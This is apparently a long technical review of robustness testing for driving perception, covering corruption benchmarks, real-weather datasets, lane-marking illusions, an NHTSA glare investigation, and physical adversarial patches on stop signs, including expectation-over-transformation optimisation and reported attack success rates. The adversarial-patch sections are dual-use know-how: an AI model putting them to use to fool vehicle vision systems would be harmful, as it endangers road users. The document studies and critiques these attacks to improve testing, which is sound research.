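Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019 in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, and it set the pattern for later benchmarks. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five severity levels. Three are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, and four (snow, frost, fog and brightness) imitate weather and light. The other four are contrast changes, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks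 and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and average the 15 ratios. A score of 70% means the classifier makes, on average, 30% fewer errors than AlexNet.

Later in 2019, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied the same 15 corruptions to object detection, including street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They compare each detector with itself on clean images. If P(c, s) is the detector's average precision under corruption c at severity s, its mean performance under corruption is

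mPC = (1 / (N_c × N_s)) × Σ_c Σ_s P(c, s),

where N_c is the number of corruptions and N_s the number of severity levels. Its relative performance is rPC = mPC / P_clean.

A hypothetical detector has an average precision of 40 on clean images and is tested on two corruptions at five levels of severity. In fog it scores 36, 33, 30, 26 and 20, which averages 29. In noise it scores 32, 26, 18, 10 and 4, which averages 18. The mean of the two averages gives an mPC of 23.5, and dividing that by the clean score of 40 gives an rPC of 59%. A second detector that scores 30 on clean images and averages 21 on corrupted ones has an rPC of 70%. It keeps more of its clean performance but still scores lower on corrupted images, so a buyer who chose by rPC would pick the weaker detector.

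The average also gives every corruption and every level the same weight. A shuttle in a dry, foggy valley encounters fog far more often than snow, and elastic distortion does not occur in car cameras at all. An rPC of 59% therefore does not mean that the detector works 59% of the time in bad weather. To estimate that, an engineer would have to weight each condition by how often it occurs in the operational design domain. The engineer would also need to know which real fog corresponds to "severity 3", because the levels are software settings with no physical unit such as metres of visibility. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used only level 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong for the models. That is a sensible way to spread out the models' scores, but it bases the strength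 of the simulated fog on how the models react rather than on real weather.

### Lidar and bird's-eye-view models

Many driving systems now combine images from several cameras, and sometimes lidar data, into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above, instead of detecting objects in each image separately. Three benchmarks from 2023 extended corruption testing to such systems. RoboBEV covers camera-based bird's-eye-view models, and its eight corruptions include darkness, snow, a failed camera and lost frames. Robo3D covers lidar, with corruptions such as fog, wet ground, missing beams and crosstalk between sensors. Dong, Kang and colleagues defined 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. In their tests, camera-only models were the most vulnerable, and models that combined cameras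 with lidar were more robust.

A lidar corruption changes a cloud of measured points instead of a grid of pixels. To imitate fog, software deletes distant points whose echo would be too weak to detect and adds false ones near the sensor, where droplets reflect the pulse. To imitate a wet road, it removes points from the ground, because water reflects the pulse away from the car. A tester who corrupts both camera and lidar data must keep them consistent. If the camera image shows dense fog while the lidar points come from a clear day, a model that combines them can rely on the lidar and score higher than it would in real fog.

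### Data recorded in real weather

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A common model of a foggy image is

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

where J is the brightness of the object in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance and β measures the density of the fog. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which is close to 3/β. If visibility is 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre, and a stop sign keeps 74% of its contrast at 10 m but only 26% at 45 m. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so at 45 m its echo has only about 7% of its strength in clear air.

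The fog filter in ImageNet-C ignores distance. It lays a random cloud-like pattern over the whole picture, so a sign at 45 m may stay as clear as one at 10 m. This hardly matters for ImageNet photographs, most of which show one object at one distance. On a road, however, real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, which leaves a car less time to brake. Better simulations use a depth map of the scene, but they usually assume the fog is uniform and seldom include the glow around headlights.

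Several research groups have recorded real conditions instead of simulating them. ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, contains 4,006 labelled images, split about equally between fog, night, rain and snow, each paired with a picture of roughly the same place in clear daylight. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), Bijelic and colleagues drove about 10,000 km in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a gated infrared camera. They also recorded scenes in a fog chamber, where they could control the visibility.

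Such recordings are expensive and incomplete. Annotators struggle to outline a car they can barely see, so the labels are least reliable for the hardest images. Traffic differs between visits, so even ACDC's pairs do not show the same cars in both conditions. Recordings also under-represent the worst conditions, because crews avoid driving in them.

### What synthetic scores predict about real weather

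The most direct check is to score the same models on both kinds of data. Agnihotri and colleagues did this for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. They tested models trained on clean Cityscapes images on two datasets, Cityscapes with the 15 corruptions and ACDC. They scored each model on each dataset by intersection over union, averaged over classes, and then calculated the correlation between the two scores across models.

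| Synthetic corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 15, averaged | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Models' average scores over all 15 simulated corruptions account for 58% of the variation between models in real weather. Scores in synthetic snow account for 75% of the variation in real snow, but scores in synthetic fog account for only 12% of the variation in real fog. These percentages are squared correlations, which give the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit to the other accounts for. Models' worst scores over the 15 corruptions correlated slightly better with the real results than their average scores did.

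Synthetic frost predicted the results in real fog much better than synthetic fog did, even though the frost filter lays a semi-transparent photograph of ice crystals over the image, which looks nothing like fog. Synthetic snow also looks unlike real snow to a person, yet it had the highest correlation in the table. Evidently, a corruption does not need to resemble a real condition to predict how models will rank in that condition. It may be enough that the corruption and the condition both do more harm to models that need fine detail than to models that don't.

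The low value for night is simpler to explain. The standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so the comparison was between overexposed daytime streets and dark ones. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a filter that imitated darkness would do, particularly one that added the photon noise and longer exposure of a real camera at night.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy "for relative analysis". Of the four senses of prediction, the correlations support only the ranking of systems. A correlation of 0.759 still leaves room for misranking models with similar scores, which are the ones a developer usually has to choose between. The study cannot show whether the failure rates match, because the two datasets differ in streets and cameras as well as in weather. It also cannot show whether the same cases fail, because the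 corrupted images and the ACDC images show different scenes.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the same comparison in nearly the same words, so it should not count as separate support. It draws a bolder conclusion, treating even the weak positive correlations for fog and brightness as a reason to use synthetic corruptions instead of collecting real ones. But the fog correlation is so weak that a synthetic fog score would be almost no help in choosing a model for a foggy route.

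Raw scores can also correlate because some models are better overall. If newer models beat older ones on clean images, they will probably also beat them in both synthetic and real fog, even if synthetic fog looks nothing like the real kind. To correct for this, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), and subtracted from each model's score the accuracy predicted by its performance on clean images. Suppose ordinary models that score 75% on the original test set typically score 60% on newly collected photographs. A model that scores 75% and 63% then has an "effective robustness" of 3 points.

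Most methods that raised scores on synthetically corrupted images gave little or no effective robustness to natural changes such as new photographs or consecutive video frames. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data. This is compatible with the later correlation of 0.759, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, not effective robustness. Given a high raw correlation, a buyer can expect that the model with the better benchmark score is probably better outdoors too. But the benchmark predicts less well once developers train for it, so a model retrained on synthetic fog may score higher without performing any better in real fog.

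### A stop sign in 2,028 simulated scenarios

Corruption benchmarks score separate images, but a car approaches a sign over several seconds. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors over the whole approach. They drove a car towards a stop sign at 30 mph in the CARLA simulator and ran five detectors on the car's camera images: two versions of YOLO and three transformer-based models. All five had been trained on ordinary photographs, not simulator images.

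The first set of runs covered every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four arrangements of obstructions, for a total of 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). The second set had 1,056 scenarios, with harsher weather and more obstacles, including trees, poles, graffiti and adversarial patches.

For each distance, the researchers averaged the five detectors' confidence that they saw a stop sign, counting any value below 0.20 as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay there. They calculated that distance, in metres, as

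s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), this gives 13.4 + 12.4, or about 26 m. The study used 25.55 m.

The averaging makes this a demanding test. If four detectors report the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the mean is 0.72 and the scenario fails, although a car that used any of the four would have seen the sign. In rain, though, the test is too easy, because the simulated rain runs used the dry-road limit of 25.55 m. With a wet-road friction of 0.25, an example given in the study, the same car needs 50.7 m to stop, so it could pass the test in heavy rain and still slide past the line.

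Fog and a low sun had the largest effect among the weather settings, and they did the most harm together. But in several of the worst cases, much of the harm came from an ambulance partly hiding the sign. With the ambulance there in clear weather, mean confidence was near zero at 25.55 m and did not pass 0.75 until the car was within about 13.5 m. The ambulance shortened the recognition distance by about 12 m. Adding heavy rain by day, or rain, fog and darkness together, shortened it by only about another 2 m, to 11 or 12 m.

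The effect of the weather is clearer on a sign with altered colour, contrast and texture. At the stopping distance, mean confidence was about 0.40 in clear weather with a high sun and about 0.02 in dense fog with a low sun. In some runs, confidence rose and fell repeatedly. With a tree in the way, full cloud, heavy rain and moderate fog, it rose above 0.75 at 19.55 m, dropped immediately, and did not stay high until about 8 m.

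Vassilev and colleagues also reported two runs with a real test vehicle and a person standing partly in front of a stop sign. At 10 mph, mean confidence was above 0.75 from about 28 m to 12 m, fell to 0.15 at around 10 m, and recovered at 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. At 25 mph, mean confidence was almost zero at the stopping distance of 19 m and passed 0.75 only at about 13 m. In that run all five detectors agreed that there was no sign, so disagreement between them, which the study uses as a warning of unreliable perception, would have given no warning.

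These runs confirm that a partly hidden sign can cause late or unstable detection on a real road, as it did in the simulator. Two runs are too few to show how often this failure occurs or which simulated scenarios would fail outdoors, and Vassilev and colleagues call the validation qualitative. The runs involved no fog, rain or darkness, so they did not test the study's main finding about weather. Vassilev and colleagues also acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur. In one simulation that they describe as severe glare, the sun is 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun could not dazzle a camera.

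### Shadows that resemble lane markings

Fog and noise degrade most of an image, but a shadow can mislead a model even when the image is sharp, because the shadow of a fence or cable may look like a painted line. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents LanEvil++, a benchmark built around such cases. Its 14 illusions, chosen partly from US and British crash records, are grouped into road damage, shadows, reflections and traffic that hides road markings. Examples include tyre marks, repaired cracks, the shadow of a streetlight and sunlight on a wet road.

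The researchers rendered each illusion in CARLA at up to five severity levels, and also rendered the same road without it. They trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean rendered images and tested them on 50,292 images. Accuracy is the share of points on a lane line that the detector places within 20 pixels of the true position. A whole line counts as found if more than 85% of its points are correct. The F1 score is calculated from the precision and recall of whole lines as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

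On average, the illusions cut accuracy by 5.27 percentage points and F1 by 10.49. F1 falls further because it counts a line as correct only if the share of correct points on it meets a threshold. If that share drops from 90% to 84%, which is below the threshold, accuracy on that line falls by six percentage points, but F1 no longer counts the line as correct.

Which illusion looks most dangerous depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues name shadows as the most dangerous, which reduced accuracy the most, by 7.2 points compared with about 7.0 for reflections. Averaged over the seven detectors, however, reflections reduced F1 more, by 13.4 points compared with 12.8 for shadows. Road damage did the least harm on both scores. In four driving models that combine images with language, shadows instead affected answers least and traffic most, though those scores measure the quality of a written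 answer and not the position of a line.

Severity mattered more than the type of illusion. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points at the mildest level and by 19.1 at the strongest. If all five levels had counted equally and the loss had never shrunk as severity rose, the average loss would have been at least 5.8 points. The published average of 5.27 therefore probably includes more mild cases than severe ones, and a different mix would have changed it.

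The table gives each detector's accuracy averaged over the benchmark. The last column, equivalent to rPC, is accuracy with illusions divided by accuracy without them.

| Lane detector | Without illusions | With illusions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneFormer | 90.0% | 84.7% | 94.1% |
| CLRNet | 88.2% | 83.5% | 94.6% |
| GANet | 88.1% | 80.6% | 91.5% |
| LaneATT | 78.9% | 73.5% | 93.3% |
| BezierLaneNet | 75.5% | 70.0% | 92.7% |
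| UFLD | 69.9% | 65.5% | 93.6% |
| SCNN | 69.4% | 65.3% | 94.2% |

SCNN has the second-best relative score but the worst accuracy in both conditions, like the weaker detector in the earlier calculation. The seven models rank in the same order with and without illusions, so the clean images alone would have been enough to rank them, much as the results of Taori and colleagues would suggest. Testing with illusions also shows how much accuracy the models lose. GANet, for example, almost equals CLRNet on clean roads but falls three points behind it on misleading ones.

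Whether the loss would be as large on a real road depends on the rendering. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of one detector, LaneATT, on real and on rendered images. On real roads from three datasets, the versions trained only on rendered images scored 4.6 to 7.4 F1 points lower than those trained on real images. Adding a hundred real images per dataset recovered at least half of that difference. Detectors trained on real roads scored only 48 to 58 on LanEvil++, and training on its clean images raised their scores by 9 to 15 points. Some of their errors were therefore due to unfamiliar rendered roads rather than the illusions, but a tester who runs a production model on such a benchmark would count both as weakness to illusions.

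A hundred people rated the rendered images almost as natural as real photographs, at 3.89 out of 5 compared with 3.98. These ratings are weak evidence of how a network will respond to the images, since results on synthetic snow predicted results in real snow well even though the synthetic snow didn't look real. Testing a network on matched pairs of real and rendered fence shadows would be a stronger check.

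### Reflective clothing, glare and dust

Filters also omit conditions that nobody thought to include. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found one such condition, reflective clothing, on a test track. In night tests published in January 2025, it drove three small SUVs at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore dark clothes, a reflective jacket, or clothes with reflective strips like those of road workers. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in most runs and often failed to slow for the reflective strips. The Subaru Forester avoided it in all runs but one.

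Reflective strips help human drivers because they send headlamp light straight back towards the car. Their brightness in an image therefore depends on the car's own lamps, the distance and the angle. A filter that darkens a daytime photograph darkens the strips along with everything else, when at night they would be the brightest objects in the scene. IIHS measured whether the whole car braked, so the fault could have been in the camera, the detector or a later rule. But a pedestrian detector could pass every darkness level of a corruption benchmark without being tested on a person whose reflective strips are lit by headlamps.

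Glare and airborne dust are also missing from the 15 standard corruptions. Both come up in an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Full Self-Driving is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone and that a person must supervise. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage that can precede a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents for analysis.

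The alleged defect involves both the cameras' poor performance in glare and Tesla's degradation detection system, software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, the driving system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024 and told the agency that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

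An ordinary corruption benchmark would not have tested this function, because it scores whether a model finds the car ahead in a degraded picture. The warning software has to recognise that the picture is degraded, and early enough for a person to react. At 60 mph a car travels 27 m every second, so a correct warning half a second before impact comes too late. The driver may also learn to ignore the warnings if too many are false. If the software checks once a second and wrongly reports poor visibility in 0.1% of clear seconds, the driver hears a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real fog.

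NHTSA has asked Tesla for the figures needed to judge that trade-off. *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated July 2, 2026 with a reply due on August 12, asks for the correct and false detections made by two versions of the warning software, and for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in their training and test data. It also asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. A severity level from 1 to 5 would not provide this information about measured performance under named conditions. The investigation was still open at that point, and NHTSA had not concluded that the vehicles had a defect.

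The nine crashes show that failures occurred in the field, but not how accurate any benchmark is. NHTSA's documents contain no corruption score for Tesla's software and do not give the number of drives through glare or dust that ended safely. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. In its July letter, the agency asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would supply part of the denominator for a failure rate. Calculating a failure rate in fog would also require the miles driven in fog, and comparing it with a benchmark would require running the same software version on that benchmark.

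## Printed adversarial patterns, from computer to camera

An adversarial pattern works because an optimiser has fitted it to one network or a few, whereas fog degrades an image in the same way whichever network processes it. A small change to the pattern can undo the fit, and printing and photographing the pattern changes almost every pixel. Success on stored images is therefore weak evidence of success in front of a camera, unless the optimiser allowed for those changes.

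### What printing and photography change

A white-box attack on a stored image x looks for an altered image x′ that solves

maximise log P(y | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε.

P(y | x′) is the probability that the network assigns to y, the wrong class the attacker wants, and ε is the largest permitted change. If ε is 8 grey levels out of 255 per pixel, most people would not notice the difference. The optimiser sets the value of every pixel, and the network receives exactly those values.

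A printed pattern has less contrast than its digital file. If the paper reflects 80% of the light and black ink reflects 5%, two squares that differ by 20% of the full range in the file differ by only 15 percentage points of reflectance in print. Inks also can't reproduce some screen colours, and they spread on paper, which blurs fine edges.

The camera then blends neighbouring parts of the pattern when the sign is far away. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a square 2 cm wide is only half a pixel wide in the image at 40 m. If half the squares are 20 grey levels lighter than the sign and half are 20 levels darker, a pixel that covers equal areas of each shows no change. The camera could pick up larger squares from farther away, but people would also notice them more easily.

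Even a tiny change of scale can undo an adversarial attack. In OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), a classifier labelled a cat picture as a desktop computer after an optimiser had altered it. The attack stopped working when the picture was enlarged by a factor of 1.002, which adds two pixels to the width of a 1,000-pixel image.

Sensor noise in dim light can also drown a faint pattern, and the camera's noise reduction, white balance and compression alter what is left.

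### The 2017 dispute over distance and angle

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such changes make these attacks largely harmless to vehicles, because an approaching car sees a sign from many distances and angles. A pattern might fool the detector at one distance, but most frames would still show a recognisable stop sign, so a majority vote over recent frames would detect it.

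In one experiment, researchers photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of them, and altered each with three standard methods so that a YOLO detector would miss it. They then printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. At these distances, a print 21 cm wide appears as large as a 0.75 m sign does from about 1.8 m and 5.4 m.

| Printed version | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
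|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one large step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a search for a small change | 34% | 33% |

Close up, the most effective method cut detection by more than half. From 1.5 m, the detector found altered printed signs about as often as clean ones, but it missed 72% of the clean ones, so the patterns had few detections to prevent.

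Lu and colleagues also report a "destruction rate", the share of patterns that worked on the computer but stopped working once printed and photographed. For the method with many small steps, this rate rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m. These percentages are consistent with counts of 21 out of 65 and 24 out of 28, where 65 and 28 are the numbers of clean prints the detector found. If those are the actual counts, the 1.5 m figure is based on only 28 signs.

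Greater distance did not always weaken a pattern. One set of coarser patterns, designed against a separate sign classifier, worked better from 1.5 m, where the detector found about two of 30 altered signs compared with nine of 30 clean ones. A pattern can therefore work best at a particular distance, which depends on how coarse it is.

In a road test, the researchers attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windshield. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it as a stop sign in the rest. However, it processed only two frames a second, so a car at 30 mph would travel 6.7 m between frames.

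The argument's weak point was that none of the three attack methods was designed to produce a pattern that would still work at different distances, so their failure could not show that no such pattern existed. Lu and colleagues recognized this and asked whether anyone could build a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. They also acknowledged that their attack was inefficient because it targeted some detector outputs that had nothing to do with the stop sign.

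Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* reported that OpenAI replied within five days after the paper appeared, with a printed picture of a kitten that fooled a classifier from varied distances and angles. OpenAI had optimised the picture over random changes of scale, rotation, position and noise instead of for a single view.

### Optimising over a distribution of transformations

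Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method in full and named it expectation over transformation. It looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ × E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn from T.

As before, x is the original image, y is the class the attacker wants, and P is the probability the network assigns to y. A transformation t, such as "turn by 12 degrees, shrink by a third and darken slightly", produces the image the network receives. The optimiser draws transformations from the distribution T, which specifies the possible transformations and how often each comes up. E is the average over those draws. The distance d measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily the optimiser penalises that difference.

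The optimiser cannot average over every possible view, so at each step it samples a batch of transformations, works out how changing each pixel would affect the result in that batch, and adjusts the image slightly. For a three-dimensional object, the transformation t also includes rendering the object from a given viewpoint, so the optimiser adjusts the colours on the object's surface instead of the pixels of one picture.

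The result depends on T. Suppose pattern A gives the target class a probability of 0.99 at 5 m and 0.01 at 20 m, while pattern B gives it 0.6 at both distances. If T samples both distances equally often, the average log probability is −2.31 for A and −0.51 for B, so the optimiser selects B. If 95% of the draws are at 5 m, A's average rises to −0.24 and the optimiser selects A. Its simulated success rate over that distribution would be 95%, even though it never works at 20 m, where a car at 30 mph still has room to brake hard for a sign.

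Athalye and colleagues first altered 1,000 flat images and applied 1,000 random transformations to each in simulation. On average, the classifier assigned the target class 96.4% of the time. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%, with wide variation between objects. They then had two objects 3D-printed and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59.

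The similar figures for the simulated objects and the printed turtle do not show that simulation predicted the physical rate, because the 83.4% is an average over 200 objects and the study gives no separate simulated rates for the two it printed. The photographs may also have been easier to classify than the simulated views. The classifier recognised the unaltered objects in 68.8% of simulated views on average, but it recognised the unaltered prints of the turtle and the baseball every time.

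An attack that has to work under a wider range of transformations generally needs to change the object more. By the same measure of colour difference per pixel, the average change was about 100 times as large for the simulated objects as for the flat images. An attack that works from more viewpoints is therefore usually easier for a person to notice.

These experiments refuted the general claim that changing the viewpoint destroys adversarial patterns, but they used a classifier of everyday objects, not a detector in a car. In December 2017, three of the four researchers who had said there was no need to worry largely addressed this limitation. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented patterns that fooled two standard detectors across sequences of images, and physical objects that did the same. The patterns needed large changes to the image.

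### Stickers on a real stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues had meanwhile developed Robust Physical Perturbations, a method that combined real photographs of a sign under varied conditions with simulated changes. Their best-known examples were black and white stickers on stop signs. Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, the researchers' own account, describes a video in which YOLO missed a real stickered stop sign in almost every frame. The same patterns also fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

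This result contradicted the prediction that changes in distance and angle would protect a detector in a moving scene. It did not show how often such an attack would work on other signs, with other cameras or against other networks. Whether a car would fail to stop also depends on its tracking and braking.

The original work on classifiers used a small network called LISA-CNN, named after its training set of US sign images, and later researchers kept using it to test new attacks. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) examined how much the results depended on the choice of network. They trained eight network designs on both the US images and a larger German set, then attacked each with two kinds of pattern, an inconspicuous one resembling dirt or graffiti and a more visible one. The older sign networks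 were generally easier to fool than the general-purpose designs, two of which, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both kinds of digital attack.

They then printed altered stop signs for the three older designs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table gives the share of video frames in which the network chose the wrong class the attacker wanted.

| Network | Training images | Inconspicuous | Visible |
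|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN design | US | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB-CNN design | US | 52% | 61% |
| CNN-STN | US | 0% | 0% |
| LISA-CNN design | German | 2% | 39% |
| GTSRB-CNN design | German | 3% | 5% |
| CNN-STN | German | 0% | 100% |

Of the six designs, LISA-CNN was the easiest to attack when trained on US images, but the inconspicuous pattern hardly ever worked on it when it was trained on German images. Results on the original network are not representative of sign classifiers in general.

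The digital results also predicted the physical ones poorly. When trained on US images, CNN-STN assigned 99.99% confidence to the attacker's class for the visible pattern on the computer, but never chose that class in the video. The LISA-CNN design had slightly lower digital confidence, 99.31%, but chose the attacker's class in every frame.

Part of the reason may be that the two patterns differed in strength. Pavlitska and colleagues used the same settings for every network but did not equalize the total amount of change in each pattern. The pattern for CNN-STN was so faint that the sign looked almost normal, while the one for LISA-CNN was vivid. The 0% may therefore reflect both a more robust network and a faint pattern that did not survive printing. It also does not mean that CNN-STN read the sign correctly, because wrong answers other than the intended one did not count as successes for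 the attack.

### Patches on photographs of real signs

Printing enough signs to measure an attack's success rate is slow, so most researchers simulate the print. A simple simulation pastes a square patch onto an image at full brightness. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that draws each patch as if it were part of a real sign in a photograph. It covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world.

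For each sign, software starts with a mask of the sign's pixels. It traces the outline, fills in dents caused by obstructions or labelling errors, and fits an ellipse or a polygon. Four points on that shape, such as corners, determine the homography that maps a flat patch onto the sign. A triangle has only three corners, so triangular signs get a simpler affine mapping. The researchers checked every sign by eye and corrected the errors.

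To match the light, the software changes each pixel value P of the patch to αP + β. It sets β to the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and α to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.6 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, α is 0.4 and β is 0.2. Pure white in the patch then becomes 0.6 and pure black becomes 0.2, so the patch has 40% of its original contrast.

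The researchers checked these steps on 44 pairs of photographs, showing 11 signs in four scenes with and without a printed patch. They drew the patch digitally onto each photograph that lacked one and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch. The full perspective mapping placed the patch's corners with about a third less error than only moving and scaling the patch. The typical brightness error was 0.11, or 28 grey levels out of 255.

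That test compared how the patches looked and did not measure how often they fooled a detector. The relighting also adds no noise or blur, so in a dark, grainy photograph the patch looks cleaner than a real one would.

### What the simpler simulation got wrong

Hingun and colleagues compared their benchmark with a typical simple simulation, which placed one clean drawing of each sign on street backgrounds and rotated it by up to 15 degrees. They used REAP-S, a version of REAP that groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. They tested three detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO, a transformer-based detector that is not the DINOv2 model mentioned earlier. They also tested a version of each that was trained adversarially, meaning that its training images included attack patches.

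The table gives the attack success rate. Among signs detected without a patch, this is the share that the detector missed or misread with one. A small patch measures 10 by 10 inches, and the large size is two patches of 10 by 20 inches each.

| Detector | Small, simple | Small, REAP-S | Large, simple | Large, REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
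| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simple simulation overstated the success rate in every row. The comparison is fair in that the patches had the same size in inches and the researchers set the detection thresholds so that both tests began with nearly the same share of missed signs. The optimiser made a new set of patterns for each benchmark, but the gap remained when the researchers tested patterns from the simple simulation on REAP-S. Against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, small patches made on the simple signs succeeded on only 2.7% of REAP-S signs.

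Lighting explains much of the difference. Leaving out the relighting step raised the attack's success rate by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. It also lowered YOLOF's average precision under attack by 16.8 points, while replacing the perspective mapping with simple moving and scaling lowered it by only 1.4. A test that reproduces a patch's outline exactly but shows it at full contrast can therefore greatly overstate how well the attack works.

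Detector rankings were more consistent across the two tests than attack success rates, but not consistent enough to choose a detector. With small patches, both the simple simulation and REAP-S ranked the adversarially trained DINO first and the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN second. The simple simulation then placed ordinary DINO, with a 56.9% attack success rate, ahead of the adversarially trained YOLOF, with 73.4%. REAP-S reversed that order, and patches succeeded less than half as often against the adversarially trained YOLOF as against ordinary DINO.

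In Hingun and colleagues' results for small patches, the types of sign that are more vulnerable in one test tend to be more vulnerable in the other, although they conclude that there is no clear relationship between the two tests across types of sign. If the 11 types are ranked by success rate in each test, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.85 for both Faster R-CNN and YOLOF. The rankings may be similar partly because, in both tests, a 10-inch patch covers 23% of the smallest rectangular sign but only 6% of the largest. The simple simulation is still a poor guide to which signs are most vulnerable, because it gives a success rate of 100% against YOLOF for seven of the 11 types. On REAP-S, the success rates for those seven range from 25% to 89%.

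Results from the simple simulation also depended on its settings. For many signs, changing the range of rotation used to optimise the patches altered the success rate by as much as 20 to 40 percentage points. Two teams could therefore test the same detector with patches of the same size and report very different rates without either making a mistake.

REAP may understate what a determined attacker could do, because its main tests used one patch for each type of sign. When the optimiser made a separate patch for every photograph, the success rate against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. An attacker on the road could not know the exact image in advance, but the rise shows that a low success rate depends on the attack as well as the detector. Another reason for caution is that, on the full benchmark, the adversarially trained DINO missed 9.4% of signs without a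 patch but only 1.8% with a small one, a difference the researchers attribute to overfitting to patches.

Patch size also limits comparisons with earlier work. Hingun and colleagues estimate that Eykholt's stickers covered about as much of the sign as their two large patches. Those patches cover 37% of the face of a 36-inch-wide stop sign, compared with 9% for the small patch. The high success rates of early sticker attacks are therefore compatible with the low rates for small patches on REAP.

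REAP provides strong evidence that pasting patches at full brightness exaggerates their effect, but it is itself a digital benchmark, so the physical success rate could still be higher or lower than its own figures. Tests on real vehicles provide some evidence that digital tests overestimate how well patches work. In experiments from 2025, printed patches that had worked well on the computer were much less effective on SUVs and sedans outdoors by day, outdoors at night and in indoor car parks. Lighting, viewing angle and surface texture all affected the outcome.

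### Patches designed to fool several detectors

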